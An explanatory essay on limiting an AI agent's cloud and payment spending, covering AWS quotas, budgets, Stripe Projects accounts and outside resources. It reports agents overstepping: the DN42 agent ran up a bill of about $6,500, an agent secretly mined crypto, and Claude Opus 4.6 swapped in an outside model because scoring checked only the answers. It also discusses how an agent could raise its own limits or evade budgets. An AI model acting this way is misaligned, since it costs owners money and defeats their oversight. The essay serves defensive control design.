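EC2 quotas limit the number of virtual processors (vCPUs), not the number of machines. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* gives the example of a quota of 256 vCPUs, which allows 32 machines with 8 vCPUs each or 16 machines with 16 each. Stopped machines don't count toward the quota, but reserved capacity does, even when unused. Each family of machines has its own quota. In AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centers, the default is 5 vCPUs for standard machines and zero for GPU machines. A new or little-used account may start below the AWS default.

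A quota of zero for GPU machines is a strong protection because the agent can't start any. But AWS sets quotas to suit its own service, and an owner can't lower them as he would a card limit. According to AWS's *Requesting a quota increase*, a customer can only request a value higher than the current one.

### How quotas rise

Anyone in the account with the right permission can request a quota increase. AWS supplies one ready-made policy that permits these requests and another that only allows viewing quotas. The view-only policy is the one to give an agent. AWS usually approves smaller increases automatically and sends larger ones to its support staff, who can refuse them. The process includes no check that the agent's owner wanted the increase.

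Some quota increases need no request from the customer. AWS (2025) announced in November that Service Quotas could adjust quotas based on use. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management* explains that once the customer turns this on, the software requests an increase when use passes 80% of a quota, and again at 95%. This works only for certain quotas, and AWS may not approve the request. An organization can also keep a template of increases that AWS applies to each new account, according to AWS's programming guide *ServiceQuotas*, so a new account for an agent may start with much higher quotas than its owner expects.

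AWS writes that it raises EC2 machine quotas automatically as a customer's use grows, and doesn't describe this as something the customer has to turn on. The last line of the laboratory's policy stops the agent from requesting a higher quota, but presumably doesn't stop AWS from raising it automatically. An agent could therefore raise its own quota by consistently using all of it.

AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management*, part of its advice on reliability, lists reviewing quotas only on a fixed schedule among the practices to avoid. That advice makes sense for customers who don't want a busy website to fail because it has run out of machines. An owner who wants to restrain an agent instead needs a limit that doesn't rise when use increases.

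### The greatest hourly cost

Quotas limit how much an account runs, not what it costs, but an owner can work out the cost from them. For each account *a*, region *r* and type of resource *k*, let *Q* be the quota and *p* the highest hourly price of one unit that the policies permit. The most that the agent can spend per hour is

*C* = Σ *Q*(*a*, *r*, *k*) × *p*(*r*, *k*),

where the sum covers every account, region and type of resource that the agent can use.

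Suppose the laboratory's account has a quota of 5 vCPUs for standard machines in Northern Virginia. The most expensive type its policy permits has two vCPUs and costs $0.0835 an hour, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 T3 Instances*. By default, AWS also charges up to $0.05 per vCPU-hour if the machine stays busy, so one machine costs at most $0.1835 an hour. Only two fit within the quota, so together they cost at most $0.367 an hour, or $264 over 30 days, which is well within the laboratory's $500.

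It doesn't take much to exceed $500. The table assumes the same prices everywhere and leaves out disks and data transfer, which cost extra.

| What the agent can use | Greatest cost per hour | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One account and one region, with a quota of 5 vCPUs | $0.37 | $264 |
| The same, after EC2 raises the quota to 10 | $0.92 | $661 |
| One account and two regions, with a quota of 5 in each | $0.73 | $528 |
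| Two accounts and two regions, with a quota of 5 in each | $1.47 | $1,057 |
| One account and one region, with a quota of 5 plus one large GPU machine | $55.41 | $39,893 |

The last row uses the price in DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge*, $55.04 an hour for a machine with eight GPUs and 192 vCPUs. One such machine would use up the $500 in just over nine hours. The agent could start one only if its GPU quota rose to 192 vCPUs and the laboratory removed the line on machine types, so either limit would still block it if the other failed.

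The formula omits purchases that the agent pays for in advance. In an example from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, a customer reserves four of these GPU machines for 48 hours and immediately owes $6,041. At the rate AWS listed until October 2026, the same reservation would cost $7,973. The laboratory's policy denies starting a GPU machine but not reserving one, so the agent could spend this money on machines it isn't allowed to start. The laboratory should add a sixth line to the policy that denies reservations and other advance purchases.

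The formula also works only where there is a useful quota, and some metered services have none. Amazon's file storage service, S3, charges for the amount of data stored and doesn't cap the total. For calls to AI models, quotas usually limit the rate, which can still allow a large bill. If an account may use a million tokens a minute at $10 per million, the agent can spend $600 an hour without reaching its quota. For these services, the laboratory has to deny access or rely on a budget that can trigger a denial.

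### Who and what the policies don't cover

The most important exemption from service control policies is the management account. These policies do not restrict its users or roles, even when attached to the organization's root. An owner might run an agent in this account to analyze the bill, because it holds the billing data for the whole organization. If that agent also had permission to start machines, no service control policy would restrict it. It is safer to export the billing data to a member account and run the agent there.

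Service-linked roles are also exempt. AWS's Auto Scaling, which starts and stops machines as demand changes, uses such a role, so the rule on machine types may not apply to the machines it starts. An owner can limit what the agent can request from the service, as NDX:Try does by capping each group at ten machines, or block the agent from using it.

AWS lists a few services that these policies can't restrict, including Amazon Mechanical Turk, where customers pay people to do small online jobs. An agent with access to it could hire people, and the laboratory would have to limit that spending some other way.

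Service control policies don't restrict identities from outside the organization. If the agent shares its stored files with an outside account, the laboratory's policy won't limit how that account uses them. The agent could also edit one of its own roles to let an outsider assume it. The policy would still limit what the outsider does in that role, but the outsider could still get into the account after the laboratory canceled the agent's credential.

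Resource control policies apply to the resources in an account, whoever makes the request. AWS's *RCP evaluation* suggests using them to keep out identities from other organizations. One of AWS's managed policies covers stored files, passwords and the service through which outsiders take on roles. This policy protects resources in the organization but has no effect on an account that the agent opens outside it.

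### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud arranges projects in folders under an organization. Its organization policies restrict how people may set up resources, including where, and its deny policies block particular identities from taking certain actions. The deny policies are closer to AWS's policies because a denial overrides any permission.

In Google Cloud, an organization policy on a folder or project can replace the one it inherits, whereas in AWS a lower policy can never permit what a higher one forbids. A project's owner can't make such a change without a separate role for administering policies, so the laboratory should ensure the agent can't obtain that role. Google has no equivalent of AWS's exempt management account, because an organization policy can cover every project.

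Microsoft's Azure arranges subscriptions in management groups. An administrator can use Azure Policy to restrict the regions and machine sizes in every subscription below a group, and a subscription's owner can't remove a rule set above it. Azure Policy checks a resource when it is created or changed, regardless of who makes the request. It therefore prevents an agent from creating a forbidden machine but not from turning on an existing one, which the laboratory has to control through the agent's role.

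Google Cloud and Azure have quotas similar to AWS's. Google sets them by project and often by region. Azure limits vCPUs by subscription and region, with one quota for each family of machines and another for all families combined. An extra project or subscription therefore raises the maximum hourly cost, just as an extra AWS account does. Google also lets customers lower many of their quotas, so an owner can set a limit below the default. But anyone with permission to lower a quota can also ask to raise it again, so the agent shouldn't have that permission.

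## Cloud budgets and the delay in billing data

The laboratory's policies and quotas limit how fast its agent can spend in the cloud, but they don't track its total spending. For that, the owner sets a monthly cloud budget, and the provider compares the account's costs with it. A budget usually triggers an alert rather than a hard cap, because the provider measures use first and works out the price later. By the time the budget shows $500, the agent may have spent much more.

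A card issuer knows the price of a purchase before approving it, but a rented machine is billed by the hour, so its total cost depends on when somebody turns it off. Discounts and credits may also change the final charge. AWS can enforce a hard cap when it can price a job in advance. AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes a service that rents out quantum computers and rejects any task that would exceed the customer's remaining budget.

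### How far spending can overshoot

AWS updates its budgets up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart (AWS, 2026). A charge can take longer than that to appear, because AWS promises to refresh the underlying billing data only once a day. Google Cloud usually shows actual costs within a day but sometimes takes longer, according to its *Manage spend cap budgets*.

Let *c* be the agent's hourly cost, and *d* the number of hours between passing the budget and the moment somebody or something stops the spending. The overshoot is

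*O* = *c* × *d*.

To keep total spending within *B*, the owner has to set the budget at *B* − *cd* or lower. With a quota of 5 vCPUs, the laboratory's agent could spend at most $0.37 an hour, or less than $9 during a full day's delay, so a budget of $491 would protect the $500. If the agent could also use a large GPU machine, it could spend $55.41 an hour, or $1,330 during a day's delay. No budget could then keep spending within $500, because the agent could spend more than that before its first charge appeared. A budget therefore works best when a quota already limits how fast the agent can spend.

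### The DN42 bill

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practice running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian (2026) recounts in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that on May 9, 2026, an AI agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. The agent said its user's AWS key would expire the following week.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the operator had given the agent full access to AWS. The agent chose five machines with 48 vCPUs each, along with load balancers (which spread traffic across machines) and other services. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The agent then deployed the same template repeatedly, adding another copy of the whole setup each time. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged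 the card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

Spread over 24 hours, the original bill comes to about $272 an hour. At that rate, the agent would have passed a $500 budget in under two hours, then spent another $2,177 during an 8-hour delay or $3,266 during a 12-hour one. The total would have been roughly $2,700 to $3,800, even if the budget had then stopped everything immediately. With a 24-hour delay, the budget would have triggered only after the operator had shut the agent down. The key's expiry date offered little protection, since a week at the same rate would have cost about $45,700.

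These figures assume steady spending, but the repeated deployments probably raised the hourly cost as the day went on. If so, a delay late in the day would have cost more than the same delay early on.

The five machines had 240 vCPUs between them, so a quota of 5 would have blocked even the first. A quota of 240 would have allowed the original five but no copies. At about four cents per vCPU-hour, the rate for the laboratory's small machines, 240 vCPUs cost only about $10 an hour. Most of the bill probably came from the copies, or from charges that a vCPU quota doesn't limit, such as load balancers and data transfer. Lan Tian's account includes a section on wasting the agent's outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for.

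The evidence for the bill is secondhand. Kelly, writing on the website Waxell, points out that DN42's records of the agent's request and the operator's later email either require a login or are missing from the public archive. The remaining evidence is Lan Tian's account and the operator's report of the bill, in an email that also asked for donations. The exact amount is therefore uncertain, although five large machines and repeated deployments could plausibly produce a bill of that size.

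An owner can get a faster warning by monitoring the agent's activity instead of its spending. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records a machine's launch within minutes, while the cost may take a day to appear. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends an alert whenever someone starts a large machine. At the DN42 agent's average rate, a five-minute delay would have cost $23. A person or program still has to respond to the alert.

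### AWS budget actions

When a budget is exceeded, an owner can have AWS send an email, add a restriction to the agent's role, attach a service control policy to its account, or stop particular machines and databases, according to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*. These last three actions can run automatically or wait for a person's approval, but waiting for approval lengthens the delay.

A policy doesn't switch off machines that are already running, so the owner has to stop those too. The owner must choose which machines to stop when setting up the action, so the action presumably misses any that the agent starts later. In the DN42 case, those would have included all the copies.

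Stopping a machine may not be enough, because if it belongs to an Auto Scaling group, Auto Scaling restarts or replaces it. AWS advises adding a second action that removes permissions from the role the group uses to launch machines.

The account that holds the budget also matters. The agent can't edit a budget in the laboratory's management account, but that budget can only attach a policy to the agent's account, not stop the machines there. A budget in the agent's own account can stop them, but an agent with permission to edit budgets could delete it. The laboratory could use both, and add a line to its service control policy that prevents the agent from changing budgets.

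AWS can also act on a forecast, before the agent has spent the money. But it needs about five weeks of usage data to make one, so forecasts don't help with a new account.

### Turning off billing on Google Cloud

On Google Cloud, an owner can install a program that disconnects a project from its billing account when a budget notification arrives. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* explains that this shuts down every service in the project, including free ones. *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps* (Aleinikov, 2026) points out that databases and stored files become unavailable along with the machine running up the bill. Someone then has to reconnect billing by hand.

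This stops even machines that the owner didn't know about, while AWS stops only those on a chosen list. But the notification still arrives late, and Google doesn't guarantee that spending will stay within the budget.

Google's sample script also weakens the separation of control. It installs the shutdown program in the project it is meant to shut down, and makes the program an administrator of the whole billing account. An agent that could edit programs in that project could delete the shutdown program, or rewrite it to use its administrator powers. The laboratory should run the program in a project that the agent can't access. The laboratory should also test the program, because one version of Google's sample code only simulates the shutdown until a developer changes a setting.

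### Google's spend caps

In July 2026, Google introduced a less drastic option called a spend cap, which pauses one service in one project for the rest of the month and deletes nothing. Google made the caps generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

The caps work faster than ordinary budgets because Google estimates costs from list prices instead of waiting for the final charges. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts* that Google aims to enforce caps on AI services within minutes. Spending can still exceed the cap because the estimate takes time and requests already in progress run to completion. The customer pays for the excess. Aleinikov suggests setting the cap at 80% to 90% of the most the owner can afford to spend.

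Google's guide lists four services that a cap can cover: the Gemini API, Google's platform for building agents, and two services that run customers' programs. Aleinikov counts six, including two from Firebase, Google's app-building platform. Neither list includes ordinary rented machines, so a spend cap wouldn't have stopped an agent from doing on Google Cloud what the DN42 agent did on AWS. The caps also apply separately, so a $500 cap on each of the four services would allow $2,000 in total.

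Anyone with permission to configure spend caps in a project can lift one. The cap then stays off for the rest of the month unless someone sets a higher amount. Moving the project to another billing account also deletes its caps and restarts any paused services. The agent should not have permission to configure spend caps or change the project's billing account.

### Spend limits on AWS and Azure

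Willison (2026) reports in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that AWS announced monthly spend limits on September 16, 2026. The limits are part of a simplified version of AWS that only some customers can use so far. Convective's *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* says that AWS sells no hard cap for a whole account, which was still true for all other customers on December 4.

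When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it and stops all its resources. The limit must be at least $20, and higher if the project is already spending more. Only the project's owner can change or remove it, so the agent should have a lesser role. If the owner doesn't respond to a pause within 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

AWS describes the limit as the most that a customer will pay for the project in a month. Its guide mentions "usage that was not charged" in paused projects, which suggests that AWS does not charge for usage above the limit, at least while the project stays paused. If so, the limit caps the laboratory's bill but not the computing its agent uses. An owner worried about what the agent does with the machines would still need a quota.

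Customers can also ask AWS to block new resources about seven days before a project would reach its limit, and to pause the most expensive resources about four days before. These controls suit costs that rise slowly, but an agent that spends $272 an hour would use up $500 in less than two hours.

Microsoft's Azure has a spending limit, but only for subscriptions that come with credit, such as a free account. *AWS Free Tier vs Google Cloud vs Azure* (Aleinikov, 2026) puts the free account's credit at $200 for the first 30 days. The limit equals the credit, and Azure disables the subscription's services when the credit runs out. Pay-as-you-go subscriptions don't have this limit. Their owners can set budgets that send alerts or start a program, but these also depend on late cost data. Cloudflare, which runs programs and websites for its customers, is testing a monthly limit that can pause either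 of two products, according to *Spend Limits on a Cloudflare Workers Fleet* (Dubey, 2026).

Willison argues that hard caps should be the default and that customers should have to opt out explicitly. He expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000, though some may object that a cap could take their website offline. His argument is especially strong for an agent's account, since shutting it down needn't affect the owner's customers.

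### AI model calls and prepaid credit

Calls to AI models can be expensive even without rented machines. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its machines and ran up a $14,000 bill in one day by calling Claude models through Bedrock.

But model calls are easier to cap, because each one ends quickly and has a published price per token. The provider can update the total after every call. The overshoot then depends mostly on how many calls are in progress when the agent reaches the cap. If an agent makes 20 calls at once and each costs at most $0.50, it can exceed the cap by no more than $10.

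AWS introduced two controls on AI spending in December 2026. The first, AI budgets, can block Bedrock within minutes after spending reaches a limit, but the customer pays for calls made in the meantime, according to Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill*. Only the management account can set the block, so an agent in a member account can't control it. The budgets don't count reserved model capacity. 何 (2026) reports in *AWS 推出全新 AI 控管功能 智慧模型路由助企業大砍半數成本* that the second control, Bedrock Gateway, lets an administrator set a dollar cap for each user or department and refuses further calls once spending reaches it. The owner has to make sure that the agent can't call Bedrock except through the gateway.

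The table compares the overshoot for an agent that spends $600 an hour on model calls.

| When the spending stops | Overshoot |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after passing the budget | $14,400 |
| 8 to 12 hours after | $4,800 to $7,200 |
| 10 minutes after, as an AI budget or Google spend cap might manage | $100 |
| When the 20 calls in progress finish | Up to $10 |

Prepaid credit, which OpenAI and Anthropic both sell for their model APIs, can work like the last row. If the laboratory buys $500 of credit, its agent's calls should start to fail once the credit is gone, although the provider may take a moment to cut off access. As with a stablecoin wallet, the cap is reliable only if nothing refills the balance, so the laboratory has to turn off automatic top-ups and keep the agent out of the billing settings.

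The same applies to the free credit that AWS gives new customers, which starts at $100 and can reach $200. A user quoted by InfoQ (2025) recommends restricting the permission to upgrade such an account to a paid plan. An agent with that permission could move the account from a fixed credit to a bill with no set limit.

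## Accounts that agents open for their owners

Budgets, quotas and organization policies restrict accounts that the laboratory already has. Since April 2026, the laboratory's agent has been able to open new accounts on its behalf through a protocol that Stripe designed with Cloudflare. The laboratory might not control such an account, even if it is the customer.

### What makes an account the owner's

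Ownership of an online account has five parts. The legal customer accepts the provider's terms and owes the bill. Whoever has the administrator login can change the settings and add other users. The recovery email and phone number receive password resets. The payment method determines whose money is spent. The last part is the power to revoke tokens, the credentials that programs use instead of a password.

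The owner and the agent can each end up with some of these parts. Suppose the laboratory tells its agent to find somewhere to host a website. The agent fills in a sign-up form with the laboratory's name and card number, but gives the address of a mailbox that only the agent reads. The laboratory is now the customer and pays the bill, while the agent has the login, receives the password resets and can issue itself new tokens. The laboratory can block the card, but to take the website down it may have to convince the provider's support staff that it owns the account.

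Another company can also end up controlling the account. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* quotes a commenter who recalls that the hosting company Fly.io used to open accounts for its customers with Sentry, an error-monitoring service, but that customers could reach them only through Fly.io and couldn't transfer them.

### From a request to a working account

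The protocol is part of Stripe Projects, a command-line tool for signing up to other companies' services and paying for them. Cloudflare (2026) describes how it works when a user asks an agent to build a website and put it on a new domain. If a researcher at the laboratory did this, the steps would be:

1. The agent requests a catalog of services, which providers publish in a form that software can read, and chooses Cloudflare for the hosting and the domain.
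2. Stripe confirms the researcher's identity to Cloudflare, based on her Stripe login.
3. If Cloudflare has no account under her email address, it creates one. If it has one, it asks her to grant access through OAuth, a standard way to let a program use an account without giving it the password.
4. Cloudflare returns a token, which the tool stores where the agent can use it.
5. Stripe sends Cloudflare a Shared Payment Token, so the agent can buy the domain without seeing her card number.

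The researcher does well on most of the five parts. She is Cloudflare's customer, the account is under her email address, and she pays for it with her own payment method. Mestci (2026), reporting in *Stripe* on a talk by Rami Banna, who leads the product, stresses that the account belongs to the developer, not Stripe. But the agent can take over the account if it reads her mailbox.

The laboratory fares worse than the researcher because Stripe's developer terms (Stripe, 2026) are an agreement with "you, the individual using Stripe Projects". If she used her own Stripe login and later left, the laboratory's website might depend on an account in her name. A Stripe login belonging to the laboratory would be safer, with a mailbox that several staff can read but the agent can't.

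### Which steps need a person

An agent can accept a contract for its owner, because the tool has an option that accepts a provider's terms without prompting anyone. Stripe's command reference uses this option in an example that buys a paid analytics plan. However, InfoQ lists accepting the provider's terms as one of four steps that need a person, along with signing in to Stripe, setting up billing and deciding whether to merge the agent's code. Cloudflare also writes that humans must accept its terms.

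Stripe also advises users to sign in, link their providers and add a payment method before the agent starts, so that browser windows don't interrupt it. The agent may then be able to open further accounts unattended, although some providers will still ask for a browser login or more information.

Stripe's terms make the owner responsible for the agent's purchases, even those that exceed the agent's authority or result from a hallucination, unless Stripe made a technical error. The owner must also be acting as a business or professional, which may rule out consumer protections. The terms take effect when the Projects software is first installed, and Stripe instructs agents to install it. An agent could therefore trigger the terms itself, though a court might not enforce them against an owner who never authorized the agent to use the service.

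### One hundred dollars per provider

By default, an agent can spend up to $100 a month with each provider. Prisma, a database company, for example, checks the price of a plan against the limit before changing anything, so under the default an agent could buy its $49 plan but not its $129 one. Charges for extra use count toward the same limit.

| Providers the agent uses | Most it can spend per month by default |
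|---|---|
| 1 | $100 |
| 5 | $500 |
| 30 | $3,000 |
| All 66 that Stripe listed in November 2026 | $6,600 |

Stripe Projects has no limit on total spending. Its "global" limit is the default for each provider, not a budget they share, so the maximum total grows as Stripe adds providers. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna counted 49 providers in June. By November, the maximum across the whole catalog had risen from $4,900 to $6,600 without any owner changing a limit.

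Stripe suggests setting a limit for each provider so that the limits add up to the owner's budget. The laboratory has to count providers that the agent hasn't used yet in that sum, because the default limit applies to them too. If Stripe accepts a default as low as $1, the laboratory could allow $87 for each of five chosen providers and leave the other 61 at $1 each, for a total of $496.

A simpler way to cap spending is to use a virtual card with a $500 monthly limit as the only payment method in Stripe Projects. The card's issuer then counts every provider's charges toward one total, subject to the usual exceptions for late and excess captures.

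But refusing a charge doesn't necessarily stop the service. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* warns developers not to assume that a provider will delete a service, keep it running or notify anyone when spending reaches the limit. The laboratory is the provider's customer, so it might still owe money for use that the provider couldn't collect payment for.

Some charges may also bypass Stripe. Its agreement with providers requires them to use its payment services for the first purchase, but not for later sales that arise from their own relationship with the customer (Stripe, 2026). If the agent added another card on a provider's website, Stripe's limit presumably wouldn't cover charges to that card.

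### Who can raise the limit

Stripe's *projects billing* documents a command that raises the limit for one provider or for all of them. The agent uses the same tool and login as its owner, and Stripe describes no extra confirmation for this command. But when an agent uses the tool to send money to another business, the tool first returns the details for the user to review. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists actions for which an owner can require a second person's approval, including refunds and changes to bank accounts, but not raising a Projects limit.

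The agent's own login therefore seems to be enough to raise the limit. Stripe's instruction file for agents lists every command that begins with "stripe" among the tools they may use. As with AgentCore's sessions, an agent might raise its limit to get past a refused payment, especially since Stripe's support page recommends running the command to increase it. The $100 default is useful against a runaway loop, but it doesn't stop an agent that decides it needs more.

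Another of the tool's safeguards has the same weakness. Banna writes that agents start in a development environment, so one that goes off-script won't affect the live product, but an agent can switch environments with a single command.

Stripe recommends that companies building its service into their own products get fresh approval from an authorized user before opening a provider connection or raising a limit, and that they not let a coding agent call Stripe's interface directly. This arrangement is better, and the laboratory could do something similar by keeping the Stripe login on a separate machine, where a person or an ordinary program would run the commands and give the agent only the credentials for approved services.

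### Accounts outside the organization

Service control policies cover only accounts in the laboratory's AWS organization. The laboratory's rules on regions, machine types and quotas don't apply to an account with another provider, and that account's activity doesn't appear in the laboratory's AWS logs. Stripe's catalog includes OpenRouter, which sells access to AI models, and several companies that rent out computing, such as Railway and Render. An agent that has used up its AWS quota could get more computing from Railway, and model calls through OpenRouter wouldn't count toward a Bedrock budget.

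The agent couldn't open another AWS account this way. InfoQ reported in May 2026 that AWS, Azure and Google Cloud still required a person to create an account, and none of the three was on Stripe's list in November.

A new account can also be outside the laboratory's controls even when the laboratory already uses the provider. Cloudflare looks for an existing account under the email address of the Stripe login. If the laboratory's Cloudflare account is under its IT department's address and the researcher logs in to Stripe with her own, Cloudflare creates a second account, which the IT department may not know about.

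An owner can avoid this by linking its existing accounts before the agent starts work. The laboratory's settings then apply to whatever the agent creates, but the agent also gains access to accounts that may contain other projects. A new account keeps the agent away from those projects, so it is safer if someone sets it up properly first.

The catalog also offers email and phone services, including AgentMail and AgentPhone. An agent could use a mailbox and phone number from these services as the recovery details for accounts it opened elsewhere, without Stripe confirming who the agent's owner is.

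### Finding and closing the accounts

If the laboratory wants to shut down every account its agent has opened, it should cancel the agent's Stripe login first, because otherwise the agent could open more accounts in the meantime. Canceling the login doesn't close the existing accounts, and tokens from their providers may still work.

| Task | How the owner does it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
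| List the accounts | List all projects, then check the status of each. The spending report also breaks down costs by provider | Accounts that the agent opened without Stripe Projects |
| Take over an account | Open the provider's dashboard, secure the login and recovery details, and replace the tokens | Other users or tokens that the agent added |
| Remove a service | Use the tool's remove command, which permanently deletes the service and its data | The provider account, and tokens that the provider hasn't canceled |
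| Disconnect a provider | Unlink it from Stripe | The services, which keep running, and possibly the provider's tokens |
| Close an account | Follow the provider's own procedure | Any unpaid bill |

Disconnecting a provider removes the connection that Stripe has stored, but the services keep running and the agent's token may still work. An owner who disconnects before closing the account also loses a convenient way to find it.

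Copies of the tokens may also remain on the agent's machine. The tool writes them to an unencrypted file for use during development, and removing a service doesn't delete its tokens from that file. The agent may have copied the file, so even after deleting it, the owner needs to confirm with each provider that the old tokens no longer work.

### Accounts that start without an owner

Other services let an agent start before anyone has signed up. In June 2026, Cloudflare introduced temporary accounts, which let any agent put a program online within seconds by running one command. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes the usual sign-up process as "a wall built for humans".

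Stripe's tool can create a sandbox, a test account that can't take real payments, for an agent whose owner has no Stripe account. The agent supplies an email address, or the tool takes one from the settings of the agent's programming software. Stripe uses this address only to fill in the registration form later, so it doesn't establish who the owner is. A person can claim the sandbox and turn it into a full account, but it expires if no one claims it within seven days.

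Stripe Projects uses the reverse order, with the owner signing in first. But an unclaimed sandbox disappears after a week, while an account opened through Stripe Projects can continue indefinitely if everyone forgets about it.

Stripe is more cautious when an agent helps set up a company. The agent can prepare a draft application through Atlas, Stripe's incorporation service, but the user has to review the documents, pay, sign and submit them in Stripe's dashboard. Stripe could require the same for contracts with providers, but that would interrupt the agent each time.

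### More accounts than anyone reviews

The best argument for Stripe Projects is that it is better than the likely alternative, in which the researcher gives the agent her card number and lets it fill in sign-up forms. Providers would then have whatever name and email address the agent chose, and she would have no list of the accounts. Stripe Projects puts a known person's name on each account, hides the card number and sets a spending limit by default.

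The main objection is that agents can open accounts faster than people can review them. Stripe instructs agents to suggest three to five more services after adding one. It also offers templates for whole applications, which the tool can set up with one command. One template for a subscription business lists eight providers, though some may be alternatives. If the agent opened an account with each, it could spend up to $800 a month under the default limits. These features could make accounts multiply, but they don't show how many owners have lost track of theirs.

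A spending limit doesn't solve this problem, because many accounts are free. A forgotten free database may still contain customers' data that anyone with an old token can read.

A limit also does not prevent a bad purchase. InfoQ quotes a commenter who noticed that in Cloudflare's demonstration, the user asked for the domain superseal.club and the agent bought superseal.cc. The developer Patrick Hughes points out that such purchases "do not unwind".

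The laboratory could give each new account an expiry date, as Stripe does with its sandboxes. Whoever approves the account would set the date, and an ordinary program would remove the account's services on that date unless somebody had renewed them. Removal permanently deletes the data, so the program should warn a person first.

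## Money and compute from outside the owner's accounts

An account that an agent opens through Stripe Projects has a known customer and a default spending limit. But an agent may also obtain money or compute unconnected to its owner, and the owner's card limits, quotas and cloud budgets do not apply to those resources.

The problem is one of addition. Let *D* be the value of what the laboratory delegates to its agent in a month, and *X* the value of what the agent obtains elsewhere. The laboratory's caps can keep *D* within the budget *B*, but all they guarantee about the agent's total is

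*D* + *X* ≤ *B* + *X*.

If the agent gets $2,000 worth of computing from other people, it can use $2,500 worth in a month even though all the laboratory's caps held at $500.

An agent can use delegated resources to get outside ones, for example by doing paid work for strangers on a machine that the laboratory rents. A cap on delegated resources may also give it a reason to look elsewhere. The podcast host Robert Wiblin describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a supplied password to reach an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account had run out of credit. Opus acknowledged that the instructions called for GPT-3.5, but noted that the scoring checked only the answers. It then searched online for someone offering a free AI model and used that one, which gave it much the same resource without exceeding the credit limit.

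Nobody lost anything in this case, but the motive is common. Wiblin points out that models, in both tests and real work, usually have to finish a task before their compute runs out. He considers this the main reason a model in mid-2026 might start running agents without permission. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in mid-2026 that raising the cap on an agent's compute lets it solve harder tasks.

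### Five outside sources

| Source | What the agent needs first | Hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| Earned money | Something to sell, and an account where buyers can find it and pay | Earning more than it costs to run |
| Gifts | A willing person, and somewhere to receive the gift | Getting people to keep giving |
| A wallet that needs no identity | Software that creates a private key | Putting money in it |
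| Sellers that need no account | A wallet with money in it | Paying for computing on a useful scale |
| Other people's accounts | A credential that works, or a service that someone left open | Keeping the access once the account's owner notices |

The sources depend on each other. A wallet is useless to the agent until somebody pays the agent or gives it money, and a seller that doesn't require an account still requires payment. Only gifts and other people's accounts can provide compute without payment.

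### Earning a living

An agent can pay its own way once its expected revenue *R* covers its costs over the same period. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write this break-even condition as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(fees) + *C*(retries).

The costs are for calls to a language model, paid tools, rented machines and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts. Failed attempts can be the largest cost. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, on which even leading agents completed as few as 2.5%. At that rate, an agent would make 40 attempts for every project a client accepted. If each attempt cost $2, it would have to charge $80 per accepted project to break even. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so they presumably need far fewer attempts now.

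Costs are also falling. Qu and colleagues mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week, according to its developer. They also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. An agent with that running cost and that income would make about $32 a week before other expenses. But the $200 figure comes from a LinkedIn post about a single week, and the agent depended on a platform that could have closed its account.

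A longer experiment, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), had worse results. It ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. The agents' only assigned task was to keep themselves going, on a starting balance of $600. The researchers removed a standard instruction that told the agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources.

No agent earned enough to keep itself running. From May 9, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays that one agent had written and published.

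Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents' limitations and the barriers they met online. The agents could solve problems that people set them, but were much worse at finding problems whose solution would help them survive. Websites also shut them out with sign-up barriers, phone verification and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs), so people had to create accounts for them. An agent that starts with its owner's accounts would avoid some of these barriers.

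The experiment shows only how hard it was for agents to earn a living in the spring of 2026. The agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since surpassed, and the researchers kept changing the system as it ran. An agent may also try to earn money unprompted. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* mentions one that decided on its own to look for a job.

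### Gifts

OpenLife's allowance is a rough guide to what gifts could do. At $15 a day, it comes to $450 over 30 days, nearly as much as the laboratory's whole allowance. OpenLife's allowance kept the agents running for weeks after their own efforts had failed. But the donors were researchers who wanted the experiment to continue, so it is weak evidence of how much strangers would give.

Some agents have raised money from the public by issuing meme coins, cryptocurrencies whose appeal usually comes from an internet joke. Buying one is partly a gift and partly a bet that its price will rise. Qu and colleagues note that most of the agents with their own wallets rely on this income alone, which a change in one platform's rules can end.

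The person most likely to give the laboratory's agent outside money or compute may be someone who works there. A researcher whose agent reaches its $500 cap the night before a deadline could, in trying to help, give it her own card number or the password to her personal cloud account, and the cap would no longer limit what it can spend. The laboratory can forbid this, but it also needs a quick way to approve more money, or staff will be tempted to work around the cap.

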